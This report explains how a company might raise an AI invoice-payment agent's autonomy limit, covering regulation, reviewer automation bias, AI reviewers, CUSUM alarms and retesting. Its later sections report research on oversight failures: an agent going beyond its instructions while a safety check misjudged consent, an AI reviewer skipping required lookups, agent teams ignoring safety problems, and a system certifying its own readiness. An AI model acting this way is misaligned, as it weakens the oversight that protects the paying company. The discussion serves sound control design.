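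A new law, the Payment Services Regulation, will replace much of this framework. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* (April 2026) describes the agreed text, which the law firm expects to take effect by late 2027. The regulation will require providers to monitor transactions by risk and behaviour, check that a payee's name matches the account number, and reimburse more victims of fraud. The EBA will then write detailed technical standards. The fraud-rate table is part of the existing standards, so its limits could change then.

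### The UK lets firms choose their own contactless limit

The UK raised its limit for a single contactless card payment from £45 to £100 in October 2021. Since March 19, 2026, providers with strong fraud controls have been able to set their own limits. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), they can judge a payment low-risk by its value, by the total the customer has spent since last entering a PIN, or by the number of payments since then.

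The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects providers to watch their overall fraud rate for in-person contactless payments, and treats a significant rise as a possible sign that they are skipping authentication on payments that aren't low-risk. Lewis Silkin's account of the guidance mentions no reference fraud rate. Providers have more freedom than under the European rule for online payments, but they have to decide for themselves what counts as a significant rise.

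The freedom has changed little so far, and the FCA expects most providers to keep their existing limits for the foreseeable future. According to UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, card terminals and industry rules would also have to change before shops could take contactless card payments above £100. Customers may not miss the higher limit, because the average contactless payment is just under £18. UK Finance describes the fraud rate as "very low" but gives no figure with the claim, so it is a poor basis for judging whether £100 is too high or too low.

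Contactless rules also pair the limit with a cumulative cap. In the UK, customers could spend at most £300 before they had to enter a PIN. The EU allows payments of up to €50 if the customer has spent no more than €150, or made no more than five contactless payments, since last authenticating. These caps limit the loss from a stolen card even if the thief keeps every payment small.

### IDC's six conditions for autonomy

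The market research firm IDC offers the most direct published answer to the question of when an AI system should work alone. IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) requires all six of these at once:

1. Accuracy stays above the set thresholds for the activity.
2. The record covers a statistically significant number of real transactions.
3. Nobody had to correct an error of high or critical severity during the period.
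4. The audit trail is complete.
5. Every output comes with a reason and a level of confidence that reviewers can assess.
6. The proposal covers only the activity that the system has already demonstrated.

The last condition is the most useful because it would stop a company from using a clean record on $200 invoices to justify a $2,000 limit. IDC also asks for results from the buyer's own records and rejects vendors' benchmark results as evidence.

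IDC leaves each organization to set the accuracy threshold, the number of transactions and the length of the period, and to define a severe error. For vendor risk assessment, it does suggest at least 98% agreement with staff. Its signal for finance is a "sustained low exception rate with no material errors over defined period", and a manager would have to define most of its terms before using it.

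The missing numbers matter most for the third condition. If a system makes one critical error in every 10,000 invoices, a company that checks 1,240 invoices has an 88% chance of finding no critical errors, while one that checks 18,000 has a 17% chance. The more careful company would probably refuse to let the same system work alone. A rule of zero errors makes sense only with a fixed sample size, and if the sample is large, an error should lead to an investigation instead of an automatic failure.

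IDC gives an example of the notice an AI system might send when it is ready for more authority. In the example, the system processed 1,240 invoice exceptions over 90 days and staff changed 15, an agreement rate of 98.8%. The upper bound on the share that staff would change is about 1.9%. If that were the error rate, the invented company's break-even limit would be about $1,080. Even if none of the 1,240 cases had a critical error, there could still be about 14 critical errors a month among 6,000 invoices.

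However, an AI system can agree with staff and still be wrong. In IDC's example, the system also reports the figures and declares itself ready. The company should take these figures from its own logs, and a person with no stake in the decision should judge whether the system is ready.

IDC considers a falling rate of human corrections the strongest evidence that a system is ready. The rate falls when a system improves, but also when reviewers get tired and approve whatever they see. A company can tell which has happened only by checking the reviewers too.

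IDC suggests trials of 30 to 90 days, with 30 days for reconciling accounts at the end of a period. If the accounts close monthly, a 30-day trial covers one close. IDC also wants every autonomous action to be reversible, but a payment can be reversed only during its cancel window.

### Who should approve a raise

The accounts payable manager is well placed to propose a higher limit, because that department knows the invoices and has the results. But the department also gets the saved hours, so it shouldn't have the final say. Neither should the vendor, which has an even clearer interest in the decision.

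This decision needs what US bank regulators call "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as critical analysis by experts with the skill to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. In the invented company, a financial controller outside accounts payable could recheck the sample and the calculations. The finance chief would then approve the higher limit, since it depends on how large a loss the company will accept. Internal audit should stay out of the decision so that it can later examine the whole process without judging its own work.

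Two people should then enter the new limit in the system. Lowering the limit should be easier than raising it, so the accounts payable manager should be able to lower it alone.

The decision record should let someone who wasn't involved see why the company thought the raise was safe. For the move to $2,000 it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Limit from $500 to $2,000, daily cap from $60,000 to $180,000 |
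| Scope | Supplier invoices, with the phone check still in force for new payees and changed bank details |
| Version tested | Model, instructions and payment policy, each with its date |
| Plan, dated before the test | 1,950 invoices over three months, at most 12 errors |
| Result | 8 errors, upper bound 0.74%, break-even limit about $2,700 |
| Causes of error | Five part deliveries billed in full, two misread tax lines, one duplicate |
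| Not tested | Year-end invoices, and any forgery unlike the 20 the company planted |
| Expected saving | About $14,000 a month once sampled checks begin |
| Fallback | $500 with sampled checks, and the names of the staff who would do the extra reviews |
| Next review | Three months after the raise |
| Approval | Who proposed, checked and approved it, when, and why |

The date of the plan shows that the company chose the sample size before seeing the results. People will probably be most tempted to leave the list of what the company didn't test short, but it's the first place to look if something goes wrong. The causes of error are useful too. Five of the eight errors here involve part deliveries, so the company could send those invoices to a person and raise the limit for the rest.

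The company should also record the raises it refuses, because if a manager proposes the same raise every month until a test passes, the earlier failures are part of the evidence.

Individual approvals need a smaller record. *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends logging the reviewer's identity, reasons and time for every decision. It also recommends a safe default when no reviewer is available, which for a payment above the limit means holding it until one is.

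### What supervisors expect

The main US guidance on models doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued it on April 17, 2026, in a letter known as SR 26-2, which replaced their 2011 guidance. The regulators explain in a footnote that they left these systems out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for generative and agentic AI, as for anything else the guidance doesn't cover.

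SR 26-2 is also non-binding, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but some of its advice fits a review threshold well. Using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk, so a bank should consider further analysis of the new use and check whether its existing controls are enough. If a bank has to use a model before it finishes validating it, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, roughly as the ladder's early stages do.

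One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has since partly filled the gap. The OCC, which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026) on November 4 to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may look more closely at uses with serious consequences, including payment agents and systems that release payments held for suspected fraud. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it.

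The OCC scales controls to the harm a system could do and how independently it acts. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, from Tier 1, the most critical, to Tier 4, the least. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig reports that the framework also covers limits on how fast agents can act, automatic stops and tested fallbacks. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) says it also covers records good enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. A bank would need these records to explain a bad payment months later.

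Reuters reported in October that US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and how they would shut an agent down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, and the regulators declined to comment.

Singapore has gone further than the US. MAS, the regulator behind the SAFR checkpoint design, issued guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026. They cover every financial institution and every form of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Each institution must keep an inventory of its AI systems. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that the inventory should record each system's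 approved uses and the people accountable for it, and that risk assessments should consider how autonomous the system is. The current review threshold would be an obvious addition to a payment agent's entry.

Institutions have until October 7, 2027 to meet MAS's expectations on oversight and risk assessment, and another year for those on testing, monitoring and human control. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents. Any bank in Singapore that wants to raise an agent's limit before then will have to choose its own tests.

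## Keeping human review effective

With a $500 limit, the invented company's system pays $1.2 million of invoices a month without human review, and people review the other $19.3 million. At a 1% error rate and a 50% loss share, the company loses about $6,000 a month on the unreviewed invoices. It would lose another $96,500 a month if nobody reviewed the rest. The company's losses therefore depend mostly on how many errors the reviewers catch.

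| Reviewers' catch rate | Loss they prevent each month | Loss that gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $91,700 | $4,800 |
| 80% | $77,200 | $19,300 |
| 60% | $57,900 | $38,600 |
| 40% | $38,600 | $57,900 |

When reviewers catch 80% of errors, the company loses more than three times as much on reviewed invoices as on automatic ones. If they caught only 40%, the company would lose another $38,600 a month, which is most of what it saves by not reviewing small invoices. The payment records wouldn't show the problem, because an invoice with a missed error looks like any other approved invoice.

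### Why people miss errors in AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a duplicate invoice that the system recommended paying. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

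*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that resembles invoice review. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors in the figures.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number, such as confused digits | 82% |
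| Number from the wrong year or category in the table | 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what to report | 31% |

An invoice that matches its purchase order but lacks a required approval is like the last kind of error, because the reviewer has to know the rule to see the problem. The experiment had no group working without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many misses came from trusting the AI rather than from the difficulty of the task. But participants who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference.

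Rare errors are also harder to catch. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them made the same mistake. The students were novices and got no feedback during the main test, so their miss rate is a poor guide to how many errors accounts staff would miss. But if only one invoice in 100 contains an error, a reviewer has even less reason than the students did to expect one.

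Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than online workers paid by the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All of those four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of bias. A company can't assume either that its clerks are as careless as online workers or that they are more careful.

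Errors of omission matter most when people review only the cases a system flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that AI flagged and corrected 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions met a target for payment errors. Correcting all of those errors raised the number to 21. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised it to 24, even at the 60% correction rate.

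### How approval becomes a habit

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each action or run with every action approved automatically. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but neither figure measures attention. A user can turn on automatic approval and watch closely, or approve every step without reading it. Only about a third of interruptions corrected the agent or gave it missing technical context, and another 17% happened because it was slow,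 stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Stepping in later works reasonably well for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it is much less useful once a payment has left the bank.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that tested attention directly. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, the setting alone is unlikely to explain such a low refusal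 rate.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public projects. Over 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months.

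Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose most. But they didn't measure code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

Some decline in checking is rational. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate and weighs checking time against the cost of a missed error. As the AI improves, this reviewer checks less, and the share of work that goes out with an error stays the same until checking is no longer worthwhile. A company that buys a better model may therefore get faster reviews instead of fewer wrong payments.

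### Testing whether approval is real

The approval rate is a poor test of reviewers. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its decisions, which is almost the same rate as a careless reviewer who approves everything.

Hsu and colleagues class a system as more autonomous than its settings indicate if its reviewers approve by reflex. To detect this, they examine the approval logs for how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows what the action will affect. They also suggest testing reviewers with proposals that contain known errors, and blocking those actions before they take effect. Even an outside assessor needs the firm's logs for this, because a laboratory test can't show how staff behave at work.

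Each measure can mislead if the company uses it alone.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the invoice open | Many approvals within seconds | Fixed monthly subscriptions |
| Edits and rejections | Far fewer than the known error rate implies | The system has improved |
| Inserted errors caught | The share falls | This month's errors were harder |

Review time should be measured from when the reviewer opens the invoice. Yu and colleagues could measure only the time from code submission to review, which rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because code waited longer in the queue. A long review also doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on correct ones.

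The company can calculate how many edits and rejections to expect. At a 1% error rate, the 4,000 invoices that people review each month contain about 40 errors, so reviewers who catch 80% should correct about 32. If they correct only 10, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have become worse at catching errors. The company can find out which by inserting a known number of errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

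### Measuring the catch rate with inserted errors

The company could run the test like this:

1. Someone outside accounts payable copies recent invoices and builds one fault into each, such as a wrong amount, a duplicate, a changed bank account or a missing approval.
2. The software adds the copies to the normal queue over a month, each with a recommendation to pay, and blocks payment whatever the reviewer decides.
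3. Reviewers know that the company inserts errors, but not when or where.
4. After each decision, the software tells the reviewer that the invoice was a test and what was wrong with it. It then keeps the test out of the ledger and the system's error rate.

If a reviewer tries to phone a supplier about a test invoice, the software should reveal that it is a test before the call. Reviewing 50 test invoices costs $400, and preparing them takes additional time.

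Suppose reviewers catch 40 of the 50. The measured catch rate is 80%, but with only 50 cases, it could differ a lot from the true rate by chance. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05, 40, 11) gives a 95% lower bound of a little under 69%, and BETA.INV(0.95, 41, 10) gives an upper bound of just under 89%.

| Catch rate used | Break-even limit at 1% errors | Break-even limit at 3% errors | Monthly loss past reviewers at 1% errors |
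|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, 68.4% | $2,340 | $780 | $30,500 |
| Measured, 80% | $2,000 | $667 | $19,300 |
| Upper bound, 88.7% | $1,800 | $600 | $10,900 |

Using the lower bound raises the calculated cautious limit from $667 to about $780, but only because a weaker review is worth less, so it isn't a reason to raise the actual limit. A cautious company should use the upper bound to calculate the limit and the lower bound to estimate how much it could lose. The $500 limit is below break-even in every row.

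A larger test narrows the range. If reviewers caught 160 of 200 errors, the lower bound would be about 75%. Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. With three reviewers, each would see only about 17 of the 50 errors, too few to show that a reviewer who caught 13 is worse than one who caught 14.

The types of error used in a test can matter as much as the number of errors. If half the system's real errors were number mix-ups and half were broken rules, reviewers with the catch rates in Beck and colleagues' experiment would find about 57% of them. If the test contained only number mix-ups, the measured catch rate would be 82%. The company should use the same mix of errors it found in shadow mode, then report results separately for forgeries and large invoices.

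Inserted errors can also improve review. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the ordinary images were cancerous. Workers also got practice images with feedback, and the share of these that were cancerous was 20% for some workers and 50% for others. Workers in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images, and their misses and false alarms were more evenly balanced. An accounts department that inserts more errors should therefore expect its reviewers to stop a few more good invoices.

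This also means the measured catch rate may not last if the company stops the tests. Adding 50 errors to 4,000 invoices raises the share with an error from 1% to about 2.2%, which could keep reviewers more alert. Inserting a few errors every week makes sense, because a yearly burst would mainly measure how reviewers behave during the burst.

### More time per invoice, less practice

Raising the limit from $500 to $2,000 would cut monthly reviews from 4,000 to 1,500. Monthly review time would fall from about 533 hours, or a little over three full-time jobs, to 200 hours.

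If the company kept all 533 hours after raising the limit, reviewers could spend 21 minutes on each invoice, but the extra time would cost $20,000 a month. At a 1% error rate, each percentage point added to the catch rate for these invoices would save $840 a month. The catch rate would have to rise by 24 points to cover the cost, but it starts at 80% and can rise by at most 20 points.

Smaller increases in review time look better. Four more minutes per invoice would cost $6,000 and pay for itself if the catch rate rose by just over 7 percentage points. Ten more minutes on each of the 300 invoices above $10,000 would cost $3,000 and need a gain of only 5 points on those invoices. More time may not produce such gains. After accounting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants caught more errors but also marked more correct figures as wrong.

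The higher limit would also give reviewers less practice. They would see about 15 real errors a month instead of 40, and 2,500 fewer invoices that show what a supplier normally charges. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which people supervising a competent automated system become slower, less engaged and more likely to approve by reflex. It is unclear how quickly this would happen in accounts payable.

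Random checks of automatic payments would restore some of the practice. At a $2,000 limit, a 10% sample gives reviewers 850 smaller invoices a month. The company should also keep at least two people trained, although the remaining 200 hours are little more than one job. With only one trained reviewer, nobody could cover holidays or notice if that person stopped reading the invoices.

### Using a second AI system as the reviewer

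The best evidence for using an AI reviewer comes from the experiment with dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers, while the testers refused 13.6%. The check's performance didn't decline during long sessions.

Testers added very little to the check, because they tended to miss the same commands. They caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. Adding their decisions to the check's would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. More careful reviewers would presumably have added more.

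AI reviewers also share errors with each other. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges, from seven model families, that was worth only about two independent votes. It also describes agents that reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably found technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context, so they complemented the human reviewers.

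Suppose people catch 80% of invoice errors and an AI reviewer also catches 80%. Together they catch 96% if their misses are independent, but only 85% if the AI catches just a quarter of the errors people miss. To measure the overlap, the company can give the AI reviewer the same 50 inserted errors and count how many of the ten that people missed it catches.

An AI reviewer's independence depends partly on what information it receives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. An invoice reviewer should similarly start from the original documents, without the first system's argument for paying.

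In an earlier test described there, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An AI that reviews invoices could similarly misjudge whether anyone has approved a payment. Anthropic doesn't recommend replacing careful human review with the check where the stakes are high.

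An AI reviewer can also trust drafts too much. Lijo had a Claude model check revenue, income and margin figures in short briefs against companies' official filings. The reviewer could look up nine lines, and its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error. About 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. No errors got through when the instructions gave the true rate. When they gave a rate of 3% instead, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure.

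Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In many reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. But it corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. A company should therefore leave the first system's track record out of the reviewer's instructions and use ordinary software to confirm that the reviewer made every required check.

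More agents don't necessarily mean more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept costs below a limit that made the 95% target impossible.

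With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as another agent's responsibility.

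Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole program. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with the power to change any part of the program, and have the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements. The gap could be much smaller in accounts payable, because an invoice usually has a right answer, whereas the agents' task forced a choice between safety and cost. But one agent could still read the invoice, another match it to the order and a third prepare the payment without any of them checking whether the company should be paying the supplier at all. One agent should be responsible for that check and have the power to stop the payment.

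For now, the safest use of an AI reviewer is as an extra check that can stop a payment but can't release one above the limit. Human reviewers should make their own decision before they see the AI's, because a second approval on the screen gives them another reason not to check the payment themselves.

### What reviewers see first

Most review screens show the system's recommendation and a button to accept it. The alternative with the best evidence is to ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the system's recommendation. For a large invoice, the reviewer could read the documents and enter the amount, the payee and whether to pay. The software would then show where the system's answer differs.

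*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that making people commit to a judgment first, or withholding information, reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for single decisions. However, three measures of this kind failed in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Entering every answer from scratch is also slow, so the company might reserve it for the 300 invoices above $10,000, where a 5-point gain is enough to cover the cost of ten extra minutes.

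Explanations help mainly when they make checking easier. In five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. An invoice screen should therefore show the invoice total next to the order total and the delivery record. A paragraph explaining why the payment looks correct adds reading without giving the reviewer anything to compare.

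Reviewers may also look more carefully at fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of proposed plans. Plans probably need changes more often, so attention may explain only part of the difference.

### Rotation and written reasons

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals by the same reviewer, but they didn't test either measure. The fall in refusals during long coding sessions indirectly supports shorter shifts, and a new reviewer may question something that a colleague has approved every month for a year. But rotation also removes the person who knows, for example, that a supplier always bills in two parts. The company could rotate one reviewer at a time and compare catch rates before and after.

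The evidence for requiring written reasons is somewhat better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which asking people to consider why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance. The most effective measures also frustrated people the most. Staff who have to write a paragraph for each of 4,000 invoices will soon reuse the same text.

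It also matters whether reviewers must give a reason for approving, rejecting or both. When Beck and colleagues made participants enter the correct value after marking a figure wrong, participants marked fewer figures wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Many approval systems create the same incentive by asking for a comment only when someone rejects an invoice. The company should ask for about the same effort for either decision, such as one line naming the document that shows the goods arrived or the one that shows they didn't.

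## Detecting failure and lowering the limit

At the $2,000 limit, the invented company's system pays 8,500 invoices a month without prior review, apart from a random sample. If its accuracy falls, nobody will notice in the normal course of work. The company has several ways to find the errors, but some take months.

| Method | Typical delay | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Same day | Anything a reviewer can see in the documents | Errors outside the sample |
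| Bank reconciliation | Next day | Payments that differ from the ledger | Wrong payments that the ledger records as made |
| Supplier complaints | Two to eight weeks | Late, missing and short payments | Most overpayments |
| Supplier statements | One to three months | Duplicates, unused credits and overpayments | Payments to invented suppliers |
| Recovery audit | A year or more | Old duplicates, missed discounts and overcharging | Money that thieves have already moved |

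In a recovery audit, an outside firm searches old payments for money the company can reclaim, usually in return for a share of what it recovers. The audit can pay for itself, but it comes far too late to provide early warning of a failure.

The slow methods are still useful for checking the fast one. If a supplier's statement shows a duplicate that a reviewer had approved during a random check, the company learns that both the reviewer and the system missed it.

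### What a 5% check finds

Suppose that after three months with the limit at $2,000, the company cuts its random checks from 10% of automatic payments to 5%, which lowers their cost from $6,800 to $3,400 a month. Staff then check 425 invoices a month, or about 20 each working day. If they catch every error, they will find about one every five working days at a 1% error rate, and about one a day at a 5% rate.

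A rise in the error rate from 1% to 5% is hard to spot because daily results vary by chance. At 5%, staff would still find no errors on more than a third of days. At 1%, they would find two or more errors in a day about once every three months. A manager who reacts to every bad day will often be wrong, but waiting for the monthly average may let three weeks of bad payments through.

### Turning finds into an alarm

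A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls with each correct decision. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) traces the version for yes-or-no outcomes to industrial quality control. Its first major field use was to detect whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level.

To set up the chart, the company chooses a normal error rate and a bad one, here 1% and 5%. The formula in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* then gives the points for each result:

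points for an error = ln(bad rate ÷ normal rate) = ln(5% ÷ 1%) = 1.61

points for a correct decision = ln((1 − bad rate) ÷ (1 − normal rate)) = ln(95% ÷ 99%) = −0.041

Dividing both by 0.041 makes the numbers easier to use. Each error then adds about 39 points, each correct decision subtracts 1, and the score never falls below zero. At a 1% error rate, 100 checks add about 39 points and subtract 99, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 5%, they add about 195 and subtract 95, so the score climbs.

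The alarm sounds when the score reaches a level set in advance. At a level of 80, three errors within 40 checks are always enough. A lower level catches trouble sooner but gives more false alarms, a conflict that *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) describes as hard to avoid in practice. For the invented company, the averages are:

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms at 1% errors | Time to detect a rise to 5% | Yearly cost of false alarms | Cost of one real rise before the alarm |
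|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 month | 2.1 days | $30,000 | $7,500 |
| 80 | 4.5 months | 3.6 days | $6,400 | $12,900 |
| 120 | 23 months | 5.5 days | $1,300 | $19,300 |

Each false alarm is assumed to put the company back at the $500 limit for a week, which loses about $2,400 of savings. A real rise in the error rate to 5% costs about $3,500 a day in extra losses. With one real rise a year, a level of 80 costs slightly less than 120 and about half as much as 40. At 80, the company can also still request reversals for some of the wrong payments, which it must do within five banking days. If the system's true error rate is 0.5%, this level produces a false alarm about once every two and a half years.

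A fault that makes every payment wrong would set off the alarm on the third check. If staff spread their 20 checks over the day, the alarm would go off just over an hour after the fault began, well within the two thirds of a day that the $2,000 limit allows. If they save the checks for Friday afternoon, the fault could go undetected for days.

Smaller rises take longer to detect. At the same alarm level, the chart takes about eight working days to detect a rise to 3% and 18 for a rise to 2%.

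When the alarm sounds, the last day the score was zero gives a rough idea of when the trouble began. Staff should start by rechecking payments made since then.

### What can make the chart late

If careless reviewers catch only 40% of errors, a true error rate of 5% looks like 2%, and the average delay before the alarm grows from under four days to 18. The company therefore has to keep inserting test errors among the random checks, without counting them in the score.

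A single chart for all invoices can also hide a rise in errors among the larger ones. Invoices between $500 and $2,000 account for two thirds of the money but get only about six of the 20 daily checks. If the error rate rises to 5% only in that group, a separate chart for the group takes about 12 days to detect the rise. Sampling in proportion to dollar value would put about 14 of the 20 checks in the group and cut the delay to between five and six days, without adding checks.

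A chart that relies on delayed data detects problems late. *CGR-CUSUM*, a study of charts for medical implants, included one that counted only whether an implant had failed within a year of the operation. That chart ran a year behind those that used failures as they happened. A chart built on supplier statements would likewise run a month or more behind, so the company should base the alarm on the random checks.

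### Changes that void earlier evidence

The chart shows that the system has got worse only after it has made some bad payments. When the company knows that something has changed, it can test the system before letting it make payments.

Hsu and colleagues attach an expiry rule to every reliability profile. Some changes void it, some require a partial retest and some have no effect. The changes that ordinarily void a profile include:

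- a model or software change that could alter the behaviour tested
- a new kind of work
- permission for more consequential actions
- removal of a critical control
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other

In one example, a bank's payment agent loses its valid profile when the vendor releases a new model version, and the governance committee sees the suspension the same day.

A profile also expires with time. Hsu and colleagues' two detailed examples each last one month, or until a material change if that comes sooner. A month is too short for the invented company to renew its evidence through random checks alone. Four errors in 425 checks would give an upper confidence bound of 2.1%, more than twice the rate the company needs to show. A rolling six months of checks is more practical, as long as nothing important has changed.

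How much to retest after each kind of change is an open question, which Hsu and colleagues list for future research. A reasonable set of rules for the invented company would be:

| Change | Limit until the retest is finished | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The old version keeps running at $2,000 | Run both versions on the same invoices for a month |
| New instructions or payment policy | The old instructions stay in use, if still correct | Replay a month of invoices and check every decision that changes |
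| New tool that only reads data | The agent works without the tool | The same replay |
| New tool that changes records or moves money | The agent works without the tool | Start again in shadow mode |
| Many new suppliers, for example after buying a business | $0 for the new suppliers | A separate sample from many of them |
| New payment type, such as foreign wires | $0 for that type | Start again in shadow mode |
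| A critical control stops working | $0 | Prove that the control works again |

The side-by-side run avoids repeating the $31,200 test of 1,950 invoices each time the vendor replaces the model. If that happened four times a year, the repeated tests would use up about three quarters of the savings from the higher limit.

Suppose instead that the old and new versions both process a month's 2,500 invoices between $500 and $2,000 and disagree on 12. Double review of those 12 costs $192. If the old version was wrong on eight and the new one on four, nothing suggests that the new version is worse, and the earlier evidence is still a fair guide to its accuracy. If the new version was wrong on ten, the company should keep the old one. This comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, so it depends on a recent full test of the old version.

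The company also needs access to both the old and new versions of the model, so it should ask for a contract that gives notice of new versions and keeps the old one available for a few months. If the vendor won't agree, the company has to lower the limit to $500 on the day of each change. Software should check every day that the model's version number matches the tested one, because the vendor's notice may go to someone who has left the company.

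After the switch, the alarm chart helps confirm the decision. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes how hospitals use CUSUM to judge whether a change in staff or organization has made care better or worse.

### How people exploit a known limit

A supplier who knows the limit can send three invoices for $1,900 instead of one for $5,700, or charge $1,980 for a job worth $1,700. Employees may help without meaning to steal anything, as when a manager tired of waiting for approvals asks a supplier to bill in parts.

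The anti-corruption organization IACRC treats several awards to one company just below a threshold, such as repeated $49,000 contracts under a $50,000 limit, as a strong indicator of possible corruption. It also warns about small firms that win many such contracts for unrelated goods, because they may be shell companies.
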